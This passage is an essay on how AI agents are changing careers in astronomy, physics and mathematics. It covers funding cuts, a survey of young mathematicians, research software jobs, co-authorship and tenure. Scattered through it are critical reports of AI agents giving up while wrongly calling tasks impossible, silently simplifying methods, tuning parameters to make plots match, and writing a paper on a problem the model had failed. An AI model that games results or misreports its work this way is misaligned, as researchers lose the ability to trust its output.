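Postdocs who have won their own funding aren't safe from this either. The University of Wisconsin's *Federal research instability risks postdoc careers, American leadership* reports that Trey Wenger, an astronomy postdoc there, missed a paycheck with rent due when NSF suddenly halted postdoc stipends, and that a court had to order the stipends restored. At the University of California, Santa Cruz, three of ten astronomy graduates were going abroad for postdocs, the local news site Lookout reported, and the astronomer Jonathan Fortney blamed funding cuts. Nationally, 29% of physics PhDs from the class of 2024–25 who weren't US citizens left the country, up from 16% a year earlier, while the share among citizens rose from 9% to 12%, Feder reports.

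No available hiring or admissions data isolate the effect of AI. Judging by the timing and by who lost places, funding and visas explain most of the losses so far. They also make an AI effect more likely later, because a professor with half the usual money has more reason to try an AI subscription instead of hiring a postdoc.

Astronomy and physics grants differ, but both fields use the same AI models, so comparing them could help separate the effects of funding and AI on postdoc hiring. If postdoc advertisements fall much further in astronomy than in physics next year, funding is the more likely reason. If they fall about equally, or fall in countries that haven't cut science budgets, AI becomes a better explanation. The clearest evidence for AI would be if grants recovered but postdoc jobs didn't.

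### The survey of young mathematicians

Brandenberger and colleagues, all mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed junior mathematicians from 17 September to 8 October 2026 and received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Of the respondents, 69.9% said their chance of continuing in academic mathematics had gone down over the previous couple of months. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), a news report on the survey, 76.3% expected AI to make an academic job harder to get.

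The 70% includes everyone whose chance fell, even if only from 90% to 85%, so it doesn't mean that 70% plan to leave. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students, and only around 40 were postdocs. The questionnaire spread through departmental mailing lists, conference group chats and word of mouth, and people who are upset about AI are more likely to fill in a form about it. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check and warn against using it to generalise about mathematicians.

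The question also didn't mention AI, though most people presumably had it in mind, since the survey was about AI and took place during an extraordinary few weeks for AI in mathematics. But according to Zhang, NSF's mathematics grants had also fallen by more than 30%, and young scientists have become this discouraged before for reasons other than AI. When Azoulay and colleagues surveyed 916 biomedical students and postdocs in March 2025, the share who thought they were likely to stay in academia was 22 percentage points lower than the share who recalled thinking so six months earlier. The researchers linked this to the changes in funding and visas. Only 8.3% of those they contacted gave complete answers, so that survey too may have attracted the discontented.

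I suspect AI accounts for most of the mathematicians' answer, because the question was about the last couple of months and the funding trouble was well over a year old by September. Almost everyone replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released its 700-odd solutions, so answers collected a week later might well have been gloomier.

The individual comments are more divided than the headline figure. One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between spending $2,000 on AI use for a professor and $40,000 a year on a postdoc, and did not trust the administrator to choose well. Another found it equally plausible that AI would increase demand for mathematicians, because the field would need more people to keep up with the results.

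These answers don't necessarily apply to astrophysics postdocs, because most of the respondents work in pure mathematics, where a problem often comes fully stated and a computer can check a proof line by line. If an agent solves such a problem, a junior researcher has little to add except an explanation. An astrophysicist still has to decide whether the correction for dust is right, which a proof checker can't determine.

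Mathematicians may be safer in another respect, because many mathematics postdocs teach. One respondent thought that specialising in teaching might now offer better job security. A department that needs people to teach calculus can't replace them so easily with an AI subscription. Most astrophysics postdocs, by contrast, do research full time, and many spend much of that time writing code.

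## People who write research software

The lead professor told the IAS meeting that AI writes code an order of magnitude better than people. His listeners included people who had written large simulation codes, and reportedly none of them objected. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* doesn't name any software jobs, so the threat to people who write research software is an inference from the professor's claim. The strength of that inference depends on how much of the job consists of writing code.

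Someone who maintains a big simulation code also tests it, moves it to new computers, reviews other people's changes and answers users' questions. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of their week, and an agent makes that part ten times faster. The agent saves 27% of the week, so three people could do the work of a team of four. The professor's claim could therefore be true and most of the job could stay the same, but one post in four could still be lost unless the institute found more work for the fourth person.

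### Running code and correct code

Agents do best at short analysis scripts, such as one that selects stars from a catalogue and plots their colours. Models have trained on many similar scripts, and a researcher can often see from the plot whether the script worked. Agents are also very good at debugging a program that crashes. It's much harder to debug one that runs without crashing but gives the wrong answer, like the star cluster script without the dust correction.

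Gas dynamics is another example. Astrophysicists use gas-dynamics codes to simulate exploding stars and the formation of galaxies, and one of the first tests of a new code is the shock tube. In the version Gary Sod published in 1978, a thin wall divides a tube of gas. In Sod's units, the gas on the left has a density and pressure of 1, while the gas on the right has a density of 0.125 and a pressure of 0.1. When the wall vanishes, the dense gas pushes to the right and drives a shock, a sudden jump in density and pressure, through the thin gas. This problem is simple enough to have an exact solution, which anyone can compare with the code's output.

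Suppose an agent writes the code but leaves out the term that turns the gas's motion into heat inside the shock. The program still runs, and the plot still has all the right features in the right order. The table compares the exact solution with what the faulty code would produce. The last row is for a much stronger shock in a gas of single atoms, where the pressure jumps 10,000-fold.

| | Exact solution | Code without the heating term |
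|---|---|---|
| Speed of the shock | 1.752 | 1.716 |
| Density just behind the shock | 0.266 | 0.274 |
| Distance the shock travels in 0.2 units of time | 0.350 | 0.343 |
| Compression in the much stronger shock | 4 times | about 250 times |

In the shock tube, the code is off by only 2 or 3%. With a tube of length 1 divided into 100 cells, the shock is less than one cell from its correct position. Even a correct code blurs a shock over two or three cells, so nobody would notice the mistake on the plot. But in a supernova simulation, the same missing term would compress the gas about 60 times too much.

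Someone can find the mistake by running the test again with more cells. With 1,000 cells, a correct code places the shock much closer to the exact position, but the faulty code's shock is still 0.007 units behind, which is now seven cells. Comparing the total energy before and after would also reveal the problem, because some would be missing.

A current agent may well run both checks without being asked, since the shock tube is a standard textbook test. It's less likely to choose the right test for an unfamiliar problem. Schwartz had to name even the standard checks before Claude ran them. A full simulation of a galaxy, with gas, stars, radiation and magnetic fields, has no exact solution. Developers test the parts separately, compare their results with other groups' codes, and then judge whether any remaining disagreement matters.

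### Rebuilding published research

The most direct measurement of this kind of work in astrophysics is a year old. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce the main results of 20 published papers. The agents received each paper's data and its text with the answers removed, but had to write the code themselves. The researchers divided the papers into 111 tasks, most written by one of the paper's authors. An agent had up to six hours, and a task counted as correct only if every number in the answer fell within a tolerance set by the paper's authors.

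The easiest tasks would take an expert a few minutes. One was to count the stars in a Gaia table that met four conditions (there are 864,268). The hardest would take several weeks. One was to rebuild the part of a simulation code called Abacus that calculates gravity. Calculating the pull between every pair of particles takes too long, so Abacus divides space into cells. It adds up the pulls from a particle's own cell and the 124 nearest cells directly, and approximates the pull of everything further away. The agent had to write both parts and compare the resulting forces with those from a slower, very precise method. The typical difference should be about 0.001%, but the code would run just as smoothly with errors a hundred times larger.

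The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 88% of the tasks but had an average score of only 22%. Counting only its best attempt at each paper raised the score to 39%, so it could do much more than it did reliably. Some agents stopped early and reported that they lacked computing power or that the task was impossible. One model typically stopped after two minutes. Other agents replaced the paper's method with a simpler one or wrote programs that were too slow to finish.

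Ye (2025), in *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench*, quotes experts who read the agents' work. One agent had to fit a galaxy's light with a standard program that works out which kinds of stars are present, but it didn't convert the data to the form the program needs. It then fitted a range of wavelengths that left out some of the features it was supposed to measure, so its figure for the quality of the fit meant little. Another agent skipped a fit and "estimated via visual inspection".

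Ye could catch the most obvious shortcuts by reading the agents' comments in the code, because the models usually noted them there. But Ye writes that plenty of other errors "fly completely over my head". A good programmer with no background in the subject would miss them too, so an institute that wants someone to check agents' code will get more from an engineer who knows some astrophysics.

The 22% is partly due to the length of the tasks. Ye points out that an early mistake can spoil almost everything after it. An agent that gets each of five dependent steps right 75% of the time will get all five right only 24% of the time. If a person corrected the first mistake, the same agent could do far more, and that is closer to how researchers use these tools.

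No newer ReplicationBench scores appear to be public, and today's models would almost certainly do much better. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists results from another test of scientific work by agents, Terminal-Bench-Science, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and its successor 74.6%. In social science, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 papers whose results people had already reproduced. For the three best agents, more than 70% of the results fell within the original margin of error, and more than 85% matched the original on whether an effect was positive or negative. Guessing would get half of these signs right, though, and the statistics in such papers are usually simpler than a gravity calculation.

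Running existing code is much easier for agents. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* requires them to reproduce a paper's results using its authors' code, and the organisers have declared the test solved. Claude Opus 4.5 solved it with the help of a better surrounding program and corrections to a few grading errors. A low score can therefore reflect the surrounding program as well as the model. This may be true of ReplicationBench, where Ye and colleagues used a simple program.

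Research software engineers often have to get a stranger's code to run. This can take days, because the code may depend on old versions of other software or on a file its author forgot to share. An institute that employs people mainly for this kind of help will soon need fewer of them.

### New hardware and new methods

Many simulation codes were written for ordinary processors, but the fastest supercomputers now get most of their speed from graphics chips. Moving a code to graphics chips can take an engineer months or years. It's a promising job for an agent because the old version provides the correct answers to check against. The old version also serves as an extremely detailed specification, and Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, writes in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that models have become very good at following detailed specifications.

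According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe reported that Claude Fable 5 made a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines in one day. Stripe estimated that a whole team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. This was a migration within ordinary business software, though, where a correct result is clearly defined, such as a payment reaching the right account.

Checking a scientific code after moving it to a graphics chip is less clear-cut. The chip adds numbers in a different order, so the rounding differs slightly. In a simulation of many particles attracting one another, these tiny differences grow until individual particles end up in quite different places. The new code can still be right if the particles form the same number and sizes of clumps as before. An agent can make that comparison, but a scientist has to decide how much difference is acceptable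 for the simulation's purpose, which takes a few days. The rest of the move used to justify a full job, so moving code is probably where institutes can cut the most hours of research software work.

Agents can also devise new methods when someone gives them a clear target. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, took the code behind 48 computer science papers and deleted the part that contained each paper's main contribution. Agents then had five hours, without internet access, to write something better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 28 cases. Experts had considered the original methods good enough to publish, so the result shows that agents can do more than copy.

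Still, the agents started with a well-chosen problem, and everything around the missing part already worked. They also had a score to beat, and in gas dynamics a single score can mislead. A method that does very well on the shock tube may fail for cold gas moving at high speed. Many codes find the heat in the gas by subtracting its energy of motion from its total energy. In cold, fast gas, both numbers are huge and nearly equal, so a small error in either can produce an impossible negative pressure. People who develop these methods know many such failures, often from experience, and someone has to list them before an agent can test for them all.

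### Maintenance and users

Many people work on a code that astronomers use for 20 years, and each change has to leave it understandable to the next person. In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change, and a maintainer decides whether to accept, or "merge", it. Cognition designed FrontierCode to measure whether an agent's changes are good enough to merge. More than 20 experienced developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The criteria in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* include correctness, test quality, style, and whether the change sticks to what the user wanted.

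Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, according to Anthropic. Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 32.4%. A change that fails any essential requirement gets zero, and the others get a weighted mark for everything on the list. A model could therefore average 49% by failing half the tasks and doing the rest almost perfectly, or by failing fewer and doing the rest less well, so the score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge half of its changes.

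Many of the new requirements concern thoroughness. For example, a user reports a bug in one part of the program without noticing the same bug in a related part. In the gas-dynamics code, an agent might restore the missing heating term in the one-dimensional routine but not the three-dimensional one. The shock tube would then give the right answer while the supernova simulation was still wrong.

People don't always meet this standard either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and the company says its reviews often found subtle problems in the originals. So 100% is not a fair human baseline for the 49.1%. The tasks also come from general open-source software and don't require any knowledge of astrophysics.

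Google has some of the best agents and every reason for its engineers to use them. AI generated 75% of the company's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Decrypt reported in October that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. Both figures can be true because an agent can write every line of a change that a person requested and corrected.

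The 88% is a share of changes, not hours, so it doesn't show how many engineers the company needs. A person might have steered one change with a single sentence and spent a week on another. Google reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that it had found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, although it was automating some parts of the work. The following month the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more bullish. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The figure may therefore already be lower than 88%, but a company where AI writes most of the code still relied heavily on engineers this autumn.

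Nobody seems to have measured how well agents help the users of research codes. Many questions are routine, such as why a run crashed or which setting controls the resolution. An agent that can read the manual and the user's files should be able to answer most of these, probably faster than a busy maintainer. Other questions show that the user has chosen the wrong tool. If someone asks how to make a simulation of large galaxies run on a very small one, an agent that tries to please will find the setting, when the user may need to hear that the code's treatment of exploding stars doesn't work at that scale.

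### The Harvard computers

Astronomy has lost a computing job before. Women known as human computers used to measure photographic plates at Harvard. One of them, Henrietta Leavitt, recorded the brightness of variable stars, which regularly brighten and fade. She noticed that in one type of variable star, the brighter ones took longer to complete a cycle. Astronomers could then use the length of such a star's cycle to work out its true brightness, and from that its distance. Edwin Hubble later used these stars to show that there are galaxies beyond our own. Leavitt made her discovery while doing work that the observatory's director, Edward Pickering, regarded as routine.

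When electronic machines took over the calculating, some human computers elsewhere found work on the new machines. Dorothy Vaughan, who had led a group of human computers at what became NASA's Langley Research Center, taught herself Fortran and became a programmer.

Vaughan's new job lasted because early computers couldn't write their own programs. Agents also create new work that research software engineers could move into, but it may not last. In a 2026 talk at Rutgers, the astronomer Yuan-Sen Ting described building an agent called Mephisto, which tries out physical explanations for the light of distant galaxies. When his group began in 2024, much of the effort went into rewriting specialised astronomy codes so that an agent could run them, which is an ideal job for a research software engineer. But Ting added that newer agents can already use such codes with less help.

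### Engineers, postdocs and students

The risk to people who write research software depends on the work they do. Employed research software engineers have the broadest jobs, and agents are still unreliable at some of the tasks that take up their time. The Research Software Alliance argues that researchers will need experts to oversee agents' code. The subtle errors agents made in ReplicationBench support this argument, but it applies mainly to engineers who understand the science. Those who mostly tidy up code, install it or make it run faster are in a weaker position.

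The risk to people who write research software may depend more on their contracts than on their skills. An engineer on a permanent contract can use the hours an agent saves to do more testing, which most research groups neglect. For an engineer paid from project money, the next grant proposal may include funding for only half a post. Few people will lose a job outright this way, and posts that were never advertised will be hard to count.

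Some postdocs build their careers on a single code. They spend years writing it, other astronomers adopt it, and they become known as the person who can make it work. That reputation has been valuable partly because rivals needed years to catch up. If a rival with an agent can write a similar code in a month, having written one will impress hiring committees less, and a postdoc halfway through a two-year contract has little time to build a reputation for something else.

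If hundreds of papers have relied on a code, many people have had the chance to find its mistakes, and its author knows which results not to trust. An agent can't quickly reproduce that experience. The author can also use an agent to add features that used to take a year. So agents are a bigger threat to people who have just started writing a code, who are usually younger, than to people whose code is already famous.

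Most students will never maintain a public code, so the main danger for them is the deskilling that worries Karamanis. A student whose agent quickly produces a correct shock tube result may never learn why the test matters. That would also leave fewer engineers who know enough astrophysics to check an agent's work.

Students may also find it harder to get a programming job outside astronomy. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of more experienced developers held steady or grew. AI is unlikely to be the only cause, because interest rates rose sharply over the same period and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic.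 But the economists found a similar pattern in other occupations where AI can do much of the work, even after allowing for changes that affected whole companies. AI agents were also far weaker in mid-2025 than they are now.

People finishing a doctorate in astrophysics are usually in their late twenties, older than the group that was hit hardest, but most have never worked for a software company. If employers were avoiding young people because they lacked experience, they may see a new PhD as about as inexperienced as a 23-year-old and more expensive to hire.

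## Established scientists: technical skill, co-authorship and tenure

In Kipping's account, tenured professors rank among the safest because of their contracts. But tenure covers less than that ranking implies, and it can't preserve the value of the skills that earned it.

### What tenure protects

A university can't dismiss a tenured professor because a machine does the same calculations more cheaply. In the United States, the usual grounds are misconduct, neglect of duty, a financial emergency or the closure of a programme. The last two leave tenured professors at a small risk from AI. A university short of money could close its astronomy programme, and administrators might find that easier to defend if AI agents were producing plenty of astronomy research elsewhere.

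Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, thinks established researchers are more likely to lose their purpose than their jobs. In *An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You*, a Halloween post on his blog 4gravitons, he imagines a mathematician who has worked on a problem for years until someone with an AI model takes it up on a whim and quickly gets much further. The mathematician will probably keep their job, because universities still have mathematics to teach, but will need a new reason to do the work.

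In an earlier post on 4gravitons, von Hippel supposes that AI can write papers as good as those of Edward Witten, a leading string theorist. Even then, he doesn't expect universities to cut positions as a direct result. Administrators have separate budgets for people and equipment, rather than a single budget from which they try to get as much research as possible. They also want to hire people who can win grants, which an AI can't apply for. He does expect people who already want cuts to use AI as an argument, and they could do so before the models get that good.

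Tenure also may not protect all of a professor's income. Many American professors receive a university salary for nine months and pay themselves for part of the summer from grants. A professor who earns $15,000 a month (an invented figure) would lose $30,000 if grants stopped covering two summer months. The university can also assign a tenured professor more teaching or take away laboratory space.

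A professor's tenure doesn't protect the rest of the group. Staff scientists paid from the professor's grant can lose their jobs when it ends, so the professor may keep a salary but have nobody left to work with.

Tenure also does not protect a post after its holder retires. In a department of 20 professors who each stay for 30 years, six or seven will retire in a decade. If the university replaces only half of them, the department loses about three posts without dismissing anyone, and postdocs have fewer jobs to apply for.

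### Solving the integral and choosing it

The best example from Kipping's podcast of a technical skill losing value is an integral that Mathematica couldn't solve and ChatGPT 5.2 could. Colleagues used to seek out the person in the department who was good at integrals, but Kipping didn't need that person to find or check the answer.

A simpler integral shows why. The area under the curve √(1 − *x*²) between 0 and 1 is a quarter of a unit circle, so the exact answer is π/4, or about 0.7854. A computer can add up the areas of a thousand thin strips under the curve and also get 0.7854. If a model had lost a factor of two, its formula would give 0.3927 or 1.5708, and even someone who couldn't follow the working would see the mismatch.

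The strips can't show whether the integral was the right one to solve. An astronomer who wants the light from a whole star but integrates over half of it will get a formula that passes the numerical test and is wrong by a factor of two. Choosing the right integral takes knowledge of the star. Until now, students learned to choose integrals while learning to solve them, so people had little reason to ask which of the two skills physicists were paid for.

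The number of established scientists at risk depends on how much of their work goes beyond technique. On 4gravitons, von Hippel describes an anonymous string theory enthusiast who expects AI to be excellent at calculating with known methods but poor at deciding what is worth calculating. Plenty of physicists agree, and expect AI to free them for creative work. The enthusiast thinks many of them don't do any creative work, and would be happy to see them go. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) are much less harsh, but they too suspect that the overwhelming majority of papers are incremental extensions and recombinations of existing knowledge, which AI is very good at producing.

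A tenured professor who writes mostly incremental papers will keep their job, but other people will have less reason to fund or cite their work.

### When three models agree

Checking is the skill most often said to be gaining value. The lead professor relied on three models to check one another. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of three models gets 10% of problems wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong on only one problem in a thousand. But suppose half of each model's mistakes come from a cause that affects all three, such as a formula that many textbooks print without the conditions under which it holds. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time, but on 5% of problems all three give the same wrong answer.

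| | Unrelated mistakes | Half the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| One model is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| All three give the same wrong answer | at most 0.1% | about 5% |
| An answer that all three agree on is wrong | at most about 0.1% | about 6% |

Agreement among the models makes an answer almost certain if their mistakes are unrelated, but cuts the risk of error only from 10% to about 6% if their mistakes are shared. In the second case, a fourth model would accept the same wrong formula. Nobody at the meeting is reported to have known which case applied to the professor. When Schwartz used three models on his physics paper, they caught many of one another's errors but sometimes all missed the same terms, so the truth is probably somewhere between the two.

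Repeatedly asking one model to check its work has a similar limit. Von Hippel compares it to rereading his own text while practising for a Danish exam. However many times he rereads it, he misses the mistakes he doesn't recognise, and eventually he starts "correcting" sentences that were right.

A check is much stronger if it reaches the answer by a different route. Pattison reports that Schwartz did his own calculations alongside Claude's and didn't show them to the model. This was wise, because a model that knows the expected answer can produce it without doing the work, and Claude had already adjusted parameters to make plots match.

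Shared mistakes are a bigger problem for a whole field than for one professor. If a second group repeats a study with the same models, its agreement with the first group is no longer independent evidence. Jimenez and colleagues describe a wider danger, homogenisation, in which methods become less varied because many groups ask the same models for advice. They think it will be worse if funders also use AI to judge proposals, because the models may favour whatever resembles past work.

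### Co-authors with one skill

Astronomers often invite a co-author to contribute one calculation or some code in an unfamiliar language. Kipping expects many of these invitations to stop. For a project called TARS, he needed the properties of graphene, figures for how much light a surface reflects, and a mechanical stress analysis. According to *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, he got all of this with AI. He already publishes papers alone, which is unusual in his field. He thinks core teams of two or three people will survive if each member is irreplaceable.

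Something similar is happening in mathematics. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) includes an unusually precise statement of what AI contributed. The mathematicians had their main ideas by February 2026. Near the end of the project, they used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to prove seven technical lemmas and propositions, one at a time, and reviewed each proof before including it. The year before, they had found ChatGPT extremely helpful for discussing existing tools in differential geometry. A colleague in geometry might once have provided both kinds of help, and might have become a co-author.

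In an even closer example, the model in OpenAI's early 2026 paper on gluons proved the general formula using an old-fashioned technique called time-ordered perturbation theory. Von Hippel notes that none of the human authors was known for using it regularly, but Schwartz, who works in the same department as one of them, does. Von Hippel would have been impressed by a student who picked up the idea by talking to people outside their group. He was less impressed by the model, which had simply read everyone's papers, but he thought the ability could be useful in such a specialised field.

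He later wrote in *It Got to My Field* (2026) that if you can't solve a problem but think someone from another field or a better programmer could, AI can probably solve it. This rule of thumb fits Kipping's prediction almost exactly.

However, AI can also create a need for co-authors. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes letting Claude look for problems that suited it, then building BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude found uses for the same calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were correct but of little scientific interest, so Schwartz brought in experts from those fields to steer the work towards questions their colleagues cared about. The paper introducing Denario has 36 authors, and Denario's developers needed people in 12 disciplines to judge the results.

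A specialist who is the only person able to do a calculation will probably get fewer invitations to co-author papers. Being able to tell whether the calculation matters may bring more invitations, often to the same person, but that help may take an afternoon and be credited only with a line in the acknowledgements.

Average author counts will be a poor guide to lost co-authorship invitations for a while. Author lists in astronomy have been growing for decades, largely because of big surveys, satellites and detectors. If 90 of 100 papers have five authors each and the other ten come from surveys with 200 authors each, the average is 24.5. If every small team drops one member, the average falls only to 23.6. If another survey paper also replaces one of the small papers, the average rises to nearly 26, even though the remaining small teams have shrunk. A fair test would leave out the big collaborations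 and compare the typical size of small teams before and after 2026. Many of this year's papers began before the IAS meeting, so papers from 2027 will be better evidence.

Losing a co-author who contributes only one skill also means losing someone who reads the whole paper. Co-authors have a reason to read the parts they didn't work on, because their names are on the paper, and they sometimes notice that the sample is too small or the dust correction is missing.

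### Garraffo's black hole

Cecilia Garraffo's failed test in the spring was a good measure of technical ability because the problem was very hard but precisely stated. In general relativity, Einstein's equations relate matter to the curvature of spacetime. Einstein-Gauss-Bonnet gravity adds terms that depend on the square of the curvature, so it differs most from Einstein's theory where gravity is strongest, such as near a black hole.

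Rotation makes black holes far harder to describe. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published an exact solution of Einstein's equations for a non-rotating black hole, but Roy Kerr didn't find the solution for a rotating one until 1963. Garraffo wanted the equivalent of Kerr's formula for the newer theory. She had already trained a neural network to approximate the answer numerically, but the network couldn't turn its numbers into a formula. Sokol reports that she saw this as a practice case for a method that, if it worked, physicists might use to explore other rivals to Einstein's theory.

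She told him that Claude and ChatGPT "failed miserably". The failure is hard to interpret, because many equations have no neat solution and this equation may be one of them. Claude wrote a paper anyway, which an experienced theorist could see through but a hurried referee might not.

Another system, Denario, had more success with alternative gravity that spring. Some such theories contain "ghosts", unphysical disturbances with negative energy that make a theory unstable. Jimenez and colleagues report that Denario identified, on its own, the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories free of ghosts. But this was a controlled demonstration, and several of the people reporting it had built Denario.

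### Nine loops for a few thousand dollars

By autumn, Garraffo's test was no longer a good guide to what AI could do in theoretical physics. In August von Hippel had publicly challenged AI companies to solve one of the big open problems in his old field, scattering amplitudes, the formulas physicists use to predict what happens when particles collide. Physicists reach the exact answer through a series of corrections called loops. Each loop takes far more computation than the one before, and most calculations stop at two or three.

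One of von Hippel's suggestions was to calculate a six-particle amplitude to nine loops in planar N=4 super Yang–Mills theory, a simplified theory that physicists use to test their methods. The idea came partly from Anastasia Volovich, who had told a conference in June that any "AI takeover" should be measured against this calculation. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), von Hippel explains that he wanted a problem that was hard because it needed a lot of computation, since nobody knows how hard a new idea is to find until someone finds it.

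Anthropic had the answer by the end of the month. According to *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, two physicists at the company gave Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, a one-sentence description of the problem, then only asked for progress reports every few hours. Claude used the "bootstrap" method, which starts with a large set of candidate formulas and uses physical laws to eliminate the wrong ones. It did the calculation in two independent ways, and more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients matched. Each calculation cost about $1,000 to $2,000.

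Lance Dixon of Stanford University and the SLAC laboratory then verified the result. Dixon had helped develop the bootstrap method, and his team had taken from 2011 to 2023 to get from three loops to eight. His job was never in danger, but Claude had used his method to take the next step in his research programme, and the company contacted him only after Claude had finished. This left von Hippel feeling "more than a little blindsided".

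Von Hippel, whom Anthropic paid for his guest post, hadn't seen the model's logs. He trusts the account partly because other physicists can try the same public model on similar problems. He doesn't think the result shows much about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs, because the method was a clear recipe that physicists had refined over several papers, and another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. He does think it shows a lot about what a theorist with $1,000 to spare can now do.

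It also casts doubt on some of the skills that were expected to gain value. In December 2025, Schwartz needed 102 tasks and a lot of patience. Nine months later, two physicists got a harder result from a one-sentence prompt, without splitting up the problem or coaxing the model through drafts. Earlier papers had set out the steps, so this won't work for every problem. But patience with a model that keeps making things up will lose its value if models stop doing so. Dixon's ability to check the answer was still useful.

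### The Yang–Mills proof and its referees

In October OpenAI announced a much bigger result, a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists base their description of the forces inside atoms on Yang–Mills theory. They had used it successfully for decades without a proof that its quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. A model produced the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

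That still left work for a committee of five senior physicists and mathematicians. David Gross, a Nobel laureate, chaired it, and another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the million-dollar prize problem that the proof half solves. They began by checking that the definitions in the Lean code meant what physicists and mathematicians normally mean by them. Their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that a computer can settle whether a proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

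The theorem that OpenAI offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on.

The same question had come up in September, when OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records a dispute over whether the formal statement matched the informal one. The proof was also for an easier version of the famous problem, with an added outside force.

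In both cases a machine completed the step that people had failed to complete, and experts had to work out what it had achieved. Douglas and colleagues plan to recruit more experts for this work. But it goes to a handful of the most senior people in the field, because they have spent decades on the theory themselves, so it won't replace many of the jobs that technical ability used to support.

Astrophysicists, whose results a proof checker usually can't confirm, will probably wait longer for a machine to do the central step. When one does, they will find it harder to tell whether it has succeeded.

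### The "sweet spot"

Rafael Martínez-Galarza trained before AI arrived, which puts him in a "sweet spot" where he can benefit from the tools without trusting them blindly. When Sokol met him, he was using Claude to contribute to a shared code and to build a machine learning model for solar physics. He could judge the results because he had done this kind of work without Claude.

Von Hippel offers two reasons why the advantage might last. Scientists rarely write down how they choose a promising idea or sense that a calculation has gone wrong, so models have little text to learn this from. And a mature scientist can draw on a whole career, while a model starts each session with only the notes someone has saved for it. But he adds that the missing text is accumulating, because people now spend their days correcting models in writing. Professors who have the advantage are writing such corrections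 themselves, and training models on them could end that advantage.

Chess is a discouraging precedent. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a person and a machine, which for some years played better than machines alone. Then the machines improved until the person no longer helped. However, programmers could measure that improvement because chess has a clear winner, and there is no similar measure of whether an astronomer chose a good question.

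Established scientists could also lose this advantage gradually. Those who no longer see every change to their code, like the lead professor after he moved to Claude, may become less able to judge the changes, and tenure gives nobody a reason to check whether that has happened.

Martínez-Galarza sees science as a social activity, by and for people, and told Sokol he saw no point in rushing to understand the universe "if that means a step back in the human experience". A tenured professor who agrees can choose to work more slowly, while an assistant professor might not be able to. This freedom may be the most useful protection that tenure offers.

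### Paying people to verify

If checking is the work that remains, someone has to pay for it. Journals mostly rely on unpaid referees, and universities promote people for new results. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, the astrophysicist David Spergel of the Flatiron Institute and nine co-authors propose rebuilding scientific institutions around verification. Five of the ten also worked on Denario, so they are asking institutions to adapt to a technology they helped build. All ten expect AI scientists to arrive in any case, and warn that the present system will break if it doesn't change.

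Some of the seven recommendations would directly change what established scientists do. A paper that relied on agents could include a machine-readable record of their use and a program that reruns the whole analysis. Journals could let software check the code, statistics and references, which would leave referees free to judge the ideas. Funders could pay for independent reimplementations and for studies designed to find flaws in a result. Universities could promote people for depth and reproducibility instead of the number of papers.

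The rerunnable program would deal with careless and invented results, such as Denario's cyclic peptides. It would help less with shared mistakes, because a wrong assumption gives the same wrong answer every time the program runs. A better remedy for those is for a second group to reimplement the work independently, provided it doesn't use the same models in the same way.

Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can police the disclosure of AI use, few funders track the variety of methods they support, and many existing incentives work against what the paper proposes. They don't estimate the cost, but if a thorough check takes one person a month, checking 100 papers a year would occupy eight or nine people full-time. Tenured professors are unlikely to do most of this work themselves. They would need experienced postdocs and research software engineers, whose jobs would then depend on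 funders valuing a confirmed result as much as a new one.
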